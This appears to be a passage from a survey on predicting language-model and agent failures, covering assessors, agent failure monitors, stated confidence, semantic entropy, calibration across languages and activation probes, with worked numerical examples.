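Removing the three ratings lowers predictive performance by only 0.01 to 0.02, although they predict failure fairly well on their own. The most likely reason is that atypicality and volume correlate strongly with many of the other demands, because the unusual questions in these benchmarks also tend to be hard and long. The other ratings therefore give the forest much of the same information.

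The supplement reports no test that removes atypicality alone, so atypicality's separate contribution is unknown. It does estimate each rating's importance by shuffling that rating's values among the questions and measuring how much worse the forecasts become. By this measure, unguessability ranked second of the 19 ratings and atypicality tenth. Much of the three ratings' combined benefit may therefore come from identifying multiple-choice questions, which would be of little use for an assistant whose users mostly ask open questions.

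Some evidence suggests that atypicality matters. Among questions on which no other demand was rated higher than atypicality, success fell as atypicality rose, with a rank correlation stronger than −0.25. But the other demands could also have risen with atypicality among these questions. A better test would use questions rated low on every demand except atypicality, as an easy task in a rare domain should be. Given the correlations between demands, ADeLe probably contains few such questions.

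### Scoring a model and its assessor together

AUROC doesn't measure how many questions an assistant could safely answer. *PredictaBoard*, the benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues that introduced the example of the two self-driving systems, measures this for a model and an assessor as a pair. The user chooses a tolerable error rate, and the assessor rejects the riskiest questions until the model's error rate on the rest is low enough. The pair scores better if it has to reject fewer questions.

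Suppose model X gets 10% of questions wrong and its assessor can't tell which. Model Y gets 20% wrong, but its assessor can identify 60% of the questions as a safe group with an error rate of only 3%. The remaining 40% then have an error rate of 45.5%. If neither assessor can distinguish questions any further, the pairs can answer these shares:

| Tolerated error rate | Model X and its assessor | Model Y and its assessor |
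|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 63% |
| 10% | 100% | 72% |

At a tolerance of 10%, X is better because it can answer everything. At 5%, X can't be used, because rejecting questions at random doesn't change its error rate. Y can still answer all its safe questions and a few of the others. An ordinary leaderboard would rank X first in both cases. Scoring pairs also gives developers a reason to make a model's failures easier to predict, even if its average accuracy stays the same.

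The method doesn't show whether a good result comes from an accurate model or an accurate assessor. Comparing several assessors on the same model helps separate the two. Like AUROC, the score also depends on the questions in the test. An assessor that identifies a large safe group in a mixture of subjects may not find one within a single rare subject.

### Agents on hard tasks

An agent that repairs software may take dozens of steps, and a failed run can waste a lot of time and money. Several research groups have therefore built monitors that read an agent's steps so far and forecast whether the run will fail. The reported AUROCs for recent monitors are often between 0.85 and 0.94. In October 2026, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues asked in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* how much of this performance comes from identifying hard tasks.

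Ge and colleagues predicted which problems in SWE-bench Verified an agent would solve, using only fixed properties of each task and no observations of the agent working on it. Their predictor reached an AUROC of 0.841 on held-out tasks. A predictor given only the problem statement reached 0.786.

An example shows how a monitor can score well without detecting bad runs. An agent attempted two problems from Django, a Python web framework, ten times each. It solved one problem nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first problem a 0.1 chance of failure and every run of the second a 0.9 chance. There are ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs. In 82 pairs, the runs come from different problems, and the predictor ranks 81 of these correctly. In the other 18, both runs come from the same problem and tie. The general formula is

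pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks)

where w is the share of pairs from the same task. Here w is 0.18, so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × (81/82) = 0.90. But the predictor is no better than a coin flip at telling which run of a given problem will fail.

With hundreds of tasks, w almost disappears. In the collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, pairs from the same model and task made up less than 0.07% of the total. For three Llama 3 models, they compared a monitor that read the run with a predictor that gave each run the failure rate from the same model's other attempts at the task:

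| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on other attempts | 0.945 | 0.5 |
| Monitor after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Monitor after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

For Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger model, the monitor's within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 throughout the first 20 turns. Two monitors from other research groups and probes of the model's internal activations did little better early in a run. In a comparison of 17 models, bad runs were easier to detect in weaker models, with a within-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models also differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that monitors built for older agents may stop working on newer ones.

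Knowing which tasks are hard can still be valuable. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a budget of 2 million tokens. When they took 500 tasks in turn, the agent solved 53 of them. When they first picked the tasks on which another model had the highest success rate for the cost, it solved 167, close to the 173 it could solve when they used its own true success rates. (The average costs came from the complete records, which nobody would have for new tasks.)

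Stopping runs early if they looked bad was much less useful. Adding a monitor to a method that already picked tasks well brought no gain. For early stopping to help, the monitor would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

### Hard issue, weak model or bad run

An agent can also fail because its model is weak. In November 2026, Shi and Assunção pointed out in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* that a hard issue may need a person, a weak model should be replaced with a stronger one, and only a bad run is worth repeating with the same model.

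Shi and Assunção analysed 3,492 runs by seven recent models on SWE-bench Verified, with one run for each model and issue. They measured an issue's difficulty by the share of 16 other models that had failed it. This measure predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92 without any information about the run, while predictors that read the first 20 steps reached only 0.62 to 0.63. When the issue's difficulty and the model's identity were already known, adding what a predictor had learned from the steps made no measurable difference.

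When several models attempted the same issue, the predictors were somewhat better than chance at telling which runs failed, with an AUROC of about 0.61. Assuming that the weaker model would fail gave 0.72. The predictors didn't receive the models' names, so they had probably learned to recognize weaker models from how those models worked. In pairs where the weaker model succeeded and the stronger one failed, the predictors ranked the runs correctly only 42% of the time.

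The best of the seven models solved 76.8% of issues, and at least one of the seven solved 86.8%. Luck can produce such a difference, so it doesn't show that each model has its own peculiar gaps, or that choosing the right model for each issue would solve many more. Suppose model A solves any issue with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.6. At least one of them will solve 88% of issues, although A is the better choice every time, and running A twice would solve 91%. Shi and Assunção simulated models whose ranking was the same on every issue, and the real difference was no larger than the simulated ones. A program that chose a model for each new issue from its description gained only 0.4 percentage points over the best single model, which could easily be chance.

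Bad runs can be separated from the other causes using another dataset, in which two Llama models attempted each of 522 issues at least four times. Issue difficulty explained 53% of the variation in results, and differences between runs of the same model on the same issue explained 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being better or worse on particular issues than its overall ability would suggest. This last effect was real, but most of the evidence for it came from about 15 issues.

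This limits how much an assessor could gain by learning one model's particular weaknesses, at least for this kind of work. But the two models were old and from the same family, and models from different developers may differ more. Variation between runs sets a stricter limit, because the task description is the same for every run and an assessor that uses only the description cannot predict which runs will fail.

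### When the domain is missing from the assessor's training set

ADeLe's AUROC of 0.75 on held-out benchmarks may be higher than it would be in rare domains, because those benchmarks came from the same kinds of AI research venues as the ones used to train the assessor and often made similar demands. Even so, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the rest. Most newer models reason before they answer, so the larger drop is probably the better estimate for them.

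Zhou and colleagues think the main problem is that 63 tasks can't cover all combinations of demands. They expect forecasts for new benchmarks to become as good as those for familiar tasks if the training set covers the combinations better. There were also too few very hard questions to find the limits of the best models.

Better coverage won't help if the ratings miss the difference that matters. In the study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, models scored 79% on a set of questions about everyday life in the US, but only 12% on a set about Ethiopia. ADeLe's scale for everyday knowledge covers what most people in a given society learn from daily life, so both sets of questions might get the same low rating. If an assessor trained only on the US questions forecast a 21% chance of failure for both sets, its expected Brier score on the Ethiopian questions would be about 0.55.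 That is much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting a 50% chance.

The atypicality rating might separate the two sets, but only if GPT-4o rated questions about Ethiopia as more unusual. The forest would also need earlier examples of unusual but otherwise undemanding questions. ADeLe's rating for everyday knowledge had one of the lowest correlations with success, which the supplement attributes to the small number of benchmark questions that depend on such knowledge. The human raters also sometimes disagreed because their cultural backgrounds differed.

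Small changes in wording cause a similar problem. According to the supplement, two phrasings of a question would normally get the same ratings, even though a model may answer them differently. The current version's scales also cover only text, not images, so it can't rate the question about the steaming mugs.

Using success rates from other agents can even make results worse. In one of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' replays, success rates from the older Llama agents guided the choice of tasks for Qwen3-Coder-480B. On a tight budget, Qwen solved 46 tasks, compared with 52 when the method started with no information about which tasks were hard.

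The easiest remedy is to grade some answers from the new domain. With 50 randomly chosen questions, the measured failure rate would usually be within 14 percentage points of the true one, which is precise enough to show that a forecast of 21% is far too low when the true rate is 88%. An assistant could then raise all its forecasts for the domain, but this wouldn't help identify the few questions the model can answer.

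## Asking the model how sure it is, and comparing its repeated answers

An assessor needs a record of graded answers, which a new domain usually lacks. Someone who can only send prompts to a model can still forecast its failures, either by asking the model how sure it is or by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers.

### Three ways to get a forecast from prompts

A user who wants to know where a minor Italian poet was born can first ask the model how likely it is to answer correctly. If the model replies "70%", the forecast is a 0.3 probability of failure. This takes only one short reply, and the user can still look elsewhere.

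The user can also let the model answer first. If it answers "Florence", the user then asks for the probability that Florence is correct.

Sampling doesn't rely on the model's own estimate at all. The user asks for the birthplace ten times in separate conversations. Suppose six answers give Florence, three give Siena and one gives Pisa. Semantic entropy measures such disagreement. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that "Florence" and "He was born in Florence, Italy" count as the same answer, and computes

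SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the share of answers in group c. In this example, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10 = 2.30. A higher value suggests a higher risk of failure. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that the method needs several runs per question and can't show why the model is uncertain.

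### Forecasts before and during a coding task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt each task. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, though most still ranked them worse than several Llama and GPT models did. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily give better forecasts.

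In a second experiment, each model received offers for nine coding jobs, one at a time. It could decline a job, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. Each model could see how its earlier jobs had turned out, but every model's average forecast of its chance of success stayed above 50%.

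GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many offers it accepted, and it earned about nothing. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half, and its profits rose even though it got no better at ranking the tasks. Its forecasts were informative from the start, but they were too high for it to decline offers. This kind of overconfidence can be corrected, but here that took several failures on similar tasks, which a user with one question can't provide.

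The researchers had switched off reasoning for these two experiments, because a reasoning model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving a forecast. They left it on for four models in a third experiment, in which ten models repaired real software and gave a new forecast after each step. The reasoning models did no better than the others. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better at the end than after the first step. Claude Sonnet models quickly became more confident on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they failed.

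*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, on runs of up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

### Too sure on hard tests, not sure enough on easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions and asked for a probability with each answer (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, May 2026). They had registered their analysis in advance. Average confidence was 88%, and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and school reading questions, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

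These tests differ in much more than difficulty, so the researchers also built one in which they could change difficulty alone. A model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and guesses the age at which they will die. It then gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability. The models gave an average probability of 34.2% for a margin of 1 year, when the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for 20 years, when the real figure was 92.0%. Between the narrowest margin and the widest, their confidence rose by 46 percentage points, while the real chance of success rose by 82.

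Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise. If confidence is only a noisy estimate of the chance of success, it will vary less than the chance itself, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. On the lifespan questions, the average correlation between stated and real probabilities was 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six.

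Underconfidence on an easy test may sound like caution, but it doesn't help to find the failures unless the model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Some models do rank their own answers well. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on competition mathematics. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.859 before it answered and 0.885 after. (The two figures come from different sets of questions, so they don't show how much seeing the answer helped.)

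Even forecasts this good reduced token use by only about 5%. Yang and colleagues kept the model's direct answer when its confidence beforehand was at least 70%, and otherwise had it check and correct its work. This solved 78.0% of problems at an average of 45,000 tokens, compared with 78.5% at 47,600 tokens when the model checked and corrected every answer.

### Asking about effort and ability instead

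Other questions may predict failure better than "How sure are you?" In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (May 2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task, from checkmate puzzles to translating proverbs. After each answer, the model rated its confidence and six other things from 1 to 10, including the effort the task had required, its ability to do the task and how pleasant the task was.

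Effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence, and pleasantness predicted little. Using each model's best rating instead of confidence raised AUROC by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Part of this gain is automatic, since the best of seven ratings can't be worse than confidence, which is one of the seven. But effort was the best predictor often enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. Effort was also less overoptimistic than confidence.

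Mixing many kinds of task can inflate AUROC, as it did with ADeLe. But the models' ratings of effort and ability largely kept their predictive value when the researchers controlled for external difficulty ratings.

Asking about effort worked best on tasks that need reasoning. When a task only required recalling a fact, confidence and ability were more often the best predictors, and effort wasn't among the top two, probably because recalling a wrong birthplace takes no more work than recalling the right one. So asking about effort is unlikely to help with rare facts.

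A model may also fail to act on a useful rating. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet had to answer every hard question, it got 28.2% right. When it could decline after considering its confidence, 35.2% of the answers it gave were right, and considering effort raised this to 39.4%. Gemini 3.0 Flash's ratings were informative, but its accuracy stayed between 52% and 54% under every instruction.

### Rating a whole task, or answering single cases

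A user with many similar questions might first ask the model how good it is at that kind of question. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, September 2025) tested this with 31 tables of data. One task was to predict from the scheduled departure whether a flight would be delayed. The researchers described each task to four models and asked them to rate their own skill in three ways. The three smaller models' ratings had little or no relation to their actual performance, while GPT-4o's had some.

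The models' answers to individual rows were more informative. A model usually predicted well when its probabilities varied widely across rows, and badly when they were nearly all the same. For GPT-4o, this spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in performance between tasks. It can be measured without knowing the correct answers, so a user can apply the same check to a batch of yes-or-no questions.

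Within a task, the rows on which a model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 were usually the ones it got right, even when the numbers themselves were badly calibrated. The AUROC for predicting errors in this way ranged from about 0.4 to nearly 0.9, and it was highest on tasks that the model did well. The signal is therefore weakest where a model performs worst, which is where a user in an unfamiliar domain needs it most. (Ren and colleagues took these probabilities from the model's output tokens, which not every provider reveals.)

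Testing the model on other questions from the same domain wasn't a good substitute. When GPT-4o-mini predicted different columns of the same tables, only 19% of the variation in its performance was between tables, and the rest was between columns of the same table.

### Why sampling misses repeated wrong answers

Semantic entropy assumes that a model without the right answer will give various wrong ones. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested what happens when it gives the same wrong answer every time. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They then measured how well several methods separated each kind of error from correct answers, using four models and two sets of questions:

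| Method | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy is thus a strong predictor of failures that vary from run to run, but it does no better than guessing on the others. This follows from the definition. If all samples agree, the entropy is 0, its lowest possible value, so no correct answer can look safer. Suppose 80% of correct answers also have an entropy of 0 and the other 20% vary a little. A self-consistent error then ties with the 80% and ranks as safer than the 20%, which gives an AUROC of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. (The few measured values above 0.5 are possible if the detector draws new samples or groups them differently.)

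A model makes both inconsistent and self-consistent errors, and its overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds, weighted by how common each is. If the AUROC is 0.9 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones, an even mixture gives about 0.68. If 80% of errors are self-consistent, the overall AUROC drops to 0.54. The share of self-consistent errors seems to be growing. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

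Reasoning also makes a model's wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match, using two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can run with reasoning on or off. If four of five wrong answers are the same, for example, 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.6. Turning reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

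The network's weights were the same in both modes, so its size and training data can't explain the difference. Reasoning still reduced the share of problems that the model got wrong in most runs, from 37% to 14% on average. But comparing repeated answers reveals a smaller share of the failures that remain.

Even strong agreement is therefore weak evidence on hard questions. Althoubi cites measurements by Ding on graduate-level science questions. When more than 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Shuffling the answer options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from the options' positions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined only answers to which a model had assigned at least 95% probability. Among these, agreement over ten runs separated right answers from wrong ones with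 an AUROC of 0.54 for a Mistral model and 0.52 for a Qwen model.

A second model is worth asking because it might catch errors that repeated sampling misses, but its agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B made the same error every time on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. That figure excludes questions where Llama gave the same wrong answer in most runs but not all. Llama was also five times as large, so it probably knew more of the answers. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an audit that found confident errors recurring across different companies' models.

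### Does confidence fall when the domain is rare?

A model's forecast of its own failures would be most useful if its confidence fell as much as its accuracy in domains it had rarely seen. The best measurements of this concern languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) tested 25 models that choose between options, such as which tool to call or whether a request is harmful. These models give each option a probability, which differs from stated confidence but serves the same purpose. The researchers asked the same questions in 14 languages, so the questions were equally difficult in each.

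For each model, they found the confidence threshold above which 95% of its English answers were correct, and applied it unchanged to other languages. These are averages for some of them, with changes from English in percentage points:

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| Indonesian | −2.3 | −0.8 | 93.4% |
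| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

Confidence falls, but on average only half as far as accuracy. A user who applied the English confidence threshold to Tamil answers would accept twice as many wrong answers as expected. The true gaps are probably larger, because the test included some questions that a language model had translated, and models did better on those than on human translations of the same questions.

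The ranking also got worse in Tamil, where AUROC fell from 0.895 to 0.853, so changing the threshold can't fully solve the problem. To get back to 95% accuracy, the models had to reject 40% of Tamil questions, compared with 15% in English.

These averages hide large differences between models. The eight built on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 3 to 6. All of them did about equally well in English, so their English results would not have shown which models would lose more.

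Older work suggests that ranking can get even worse. For one of the models in *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), confidence had an AUROC of 0.78 in languages with a lot of digital text and 0.60 in languages with little. Post-training may contribute to this. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning models to follow instructions made them overconfident, but no more accurate, in low-resource languages that the tuning data didn't include.

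When models state their confidence in words or numbers, the effect of language is less consistent. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) had models judge how difficult texts were to read and rate their confidence from 1 to 9. A 70-billion-parameter Llama gave lower ratings on French encyclopedia articles than on English ones (7.6 against 8.0), although it was more accurate in French (95% against 89%). Ratings on Greek textbooks were too high, rarely falling below 7 even though performance was poor.

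Confident wording is also an unreliable sign that an answer is correct. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. Mandarin is widely spoken, so rarity may not be the main cause of the difference.

A model's confidence about a rare fact depends on whether the subject or the answer is rare. *Popular but Wrong* asked six models who had directed a film, who had performed a song or where a basketball player was born, and measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. For films and songs, confidence rose with the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the model's answer (partial correlations of 0.17 to 0.61). The correlation with the subject's popularity was much weaker (0.04 to 0.26 across all three kinds of question). A rare subject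 therefore lowers confidence only a little if the model finds an answer that seems to fit the subject.

This also held among wrong answers. If a model named a film's producer instead of its director, for example, it would tend to be more confident than if it named someone with no connection to the film.

Accuracy was lowest on the basketball questions, where only 13% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were distinct because it kept naming the same cities. The median wrong answer had Wikipedia pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the true birthplace, so a model may fall back on famous cities when it hasn't learned the fact. Each question was asked only once, but a model that gives the same famous city for many players could easily give it every time it is asked about one player. Its repeated answers would then agree even though it had never learned the fact.

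*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that models' confidence on multiple-choice questions stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 regardless of how popular their chosen answer was, while accuracy fell from 45% when they chose an obscure option to 3% when they chose a famous one. The researchers deliberately paired obscure correct answers with famous wrong ones, so the test's design explains part of the drop in accuracy. But a useful confidence score would still have fallen along with accuracy.

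None of these results covers obscure software. Barkan and colleagues used only Python, so we can't tell from their forecasts whether a model would lower its confidence for a language such as Befunge-98.

### Questions that only look easy

An easy task in a rare domain might also draw high confidence because it looks like the many easy tasks that models get right. The studies above don't test this hypothesis directly.

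Suppose a model answers 97% of short, simple-looking questions correctly and has no information about which ones it will fail. Its best forecast is a 97% chance of success on each question, including the ones it fails every time. That forecast is well calibrated over the whole group, so training a model to be better calibrated on ordinary questions wouldn't remove the problem.

The lifespan test indirectly supports this. Each question included the margin of error, so the models had enough information to recognize the hard versions, but their confidence still changed too little. It would probably change even less when nothing in the wording reveals the difficulty. Bhatia's 15-puzzle model had a related problem, since it gave over 97% probability to its wrong first moves on a nearly finished board. But that was a probability for the next move, and nobody had asked the model to predict whether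 it would solve the puzzle.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss whether a model rates a question as easy because similar questions usually are, or because it has some information about its own answer. Two of their results suggest that the ratings reflect more than a question's resemblance to easy ones. The ratings still predicted failure after the researchers controlled for outside ratings of difficulty, and larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks.

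A direct test would use pairs of questions that look equally easy but that a model answers with very different success, such as McCoy and colleagues' ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12 for GPT-4. If GPT-4's stated confidence were about the same for both, that confidence would reflect how the task looks. If it were much lower for the rarer shift of 12, the model would have some usable information about its own weakness, which an assistant could get by asking.

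## Reading the likelihood of success from internal activations

A model's activations may contain information about whether it will answer correctly that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations to detect this information and predict whether the model will succeed. It can make this prediction as soon as the model has read the question.

### Building a probe

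As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector. Most probes of this kind use the vector at the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole question.

Building one takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of questions and save the vector h at the last prompt token, usually for several layers.
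2. Let the model answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. For each layer, fit a logistic regression that predicts the marks from the vectors.
4. Keep the layer whose probe does best on questions left out of the fitting.

The logistic regression has the form

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w · h is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant.

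Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use an even simpler method. They average the vectors of the questions the model answered correctly, do the same for those it got wrong, and draw an arrow from the wrong-answer average to the right-answer average. A new question's score is how far along this arrow its vector lies, measured from the midpoint. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 2) for right answers and (1, −2) for wrong ones. The arrow is then (3, 4), which has length 5, and its midpoint is (2.5, 0). A question at (3.5, 1) differs from the midpoint by (1, 1), so it scores (1 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.4, on the side of the right answers.

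Both methods require graded answers and access to the model's activations, which in practice means having its weights. Using a trained probe takes almost no extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway.

### From trivia to cities, sums and word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes for six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA. They then tested the same probes on five other sets of questions. For comparison, they trained assessors on the text of the trivia questions and asked the models for their confidence. These are the average AUROCs over the six models:

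| Test questions | Example | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | The name of Hinduism's four holy books | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Cities | The country Hungerford is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Notable people | The year Thabo Mbeki was born | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic medals | The winner of men's team gymnastics in 1948 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 5 plus 2 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
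| GSM8K | School mathematics in words | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessors slightly outperformed the probes on trivia but trailed them by much more on most of the other sets. The probes must therefore have captured information about the models that isn't in the text of the questions. There were exceptions to the averages, such as simple sums, where the largest model's stated confidence reached 0.91, well above its probe.

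None of the methods worked on the GSM8K word problems. The probes did well on simple sums, so arithmetic alone isn't the obstacle. Probes trained on GSM8K itself ranked its problems reasonably well, so the activations do contain useful information about them, but the direction a probe learns from trivia doesn't capture that information.

When Mistral 7B gave the birth years of notable people, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein were among the correct answers that the trivia probe scored highest. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, and it was off by ten years. The probe may mostly measure how familiar the model is with a person, which would be useful for rare subjects but couldn't reveal a mistake about a famous one.

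The probes often gave their lowest scores to questions that the model answered with "I don't know". The researchers marked these answers as wrong, so part of the probes' success comes from predicting them, and a user would notice such answers without a warning.

### What students find hard and what a model gets wrong

A probe could also work by estimating how hard a question is for people. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested this with about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. Each problem had a difficulty score based on students' results. The researchers trained one probe to predict that score and another to predict the model's own success rate, and measured the rank correlation between prediction and truth:

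| Target | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Model's own success rate | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The activations thus contain a good estimate of what students find hard and a poorer one of what the model will get wrong. The two kinds of difficulty diverge as GPT-OSS reasons for longer. At every level of effort, the probe for the model's own success predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did. GPT-OSS wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it could reliably solve them.

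Across three mathematics benchmarks, raising the effort from low to high increased GPT-OSS's average accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The average AUROC is uncertain because one benchmark has only 30 test problems, and GPT-OSS failed just two of them at high effort. However, the probe's performance also declined on the competition problems, which are a much larger test. A small neural network used in place of the logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may remain in a form that a linear probe can't use. But similar networks were worse than linear probes at predicting GPT-OSS's success rates.

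Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes for routing, which means choosing a model for each question. They picked the option with the highest value of

p − λc

where p is the probe's forecast of success, c is the option's typical cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.1, a small model has a forecast of 0.90 and a cost of 0.1, and a large one has a forecast of 0.95 and a cost of 1. The small model wins by 0.89 to 0.85.

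On the MATH benchmark, routing among five options matched the best option's 92% accuracy at 70% lower cost. The saving was 37% on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model was already as accurate as GPT-OSS at high effort for about a seventh of the cost, so sending it every question would have saved as much as a good router could. The costs used for routing covered only the models' output, but in practice each model must also read the question before its probe can make a forecast.

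### Length, wording and obscurity

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, June 2026) reports one of the highest scores for a probe that predicts success before the model answers. Qwen3-4B attempted 444 programming problems and solved 40%. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a predictor using only the prompt's token count.

The comparison with length matters because longer problems tend to be harder, and a model's activations may reflect how much text it has read. A probe that learned only to measure length would still beat guessing, but counting tokens gives the same information without access to the weights. Such a probe would also predict success on short questions, so it would miss failures on short, simple questions in rare domains.

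Di Cicco therefore fitted a straight line from prompt length to each of the 2,560 numbers, subtracted the line's prediction, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's AUROC was 0.842, so length explains little of the result. The wording might explain more, because on the same programming benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a classifier using only the words of the problem scored as high as 0.86 for one of their models. On mathematics, prompt length alone scored higher than the probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.73 versus 0.68).

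*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much the measured benefit of activations can depend on the baseline. Adding activations raised AUROC by 0.153 over a predictor based on the model's token probabilities, but by only about 0.05 when that predictor also used six features of the question.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether probes help when all the questions are obscure. His benchmark includes 153 questions about little-known facts that were probably in the models' training data, such as who won the Academy Award for best actor in 1968. Qwen3-1.7B answered a third of them correctly. On these questions, its probe was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best classifier that used only features of the question. For Llama 3.2 3B, Kazei estimates that the probe was 12 points more accurate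 than the best such classifier. With so few questions, either difference could be due to chance.

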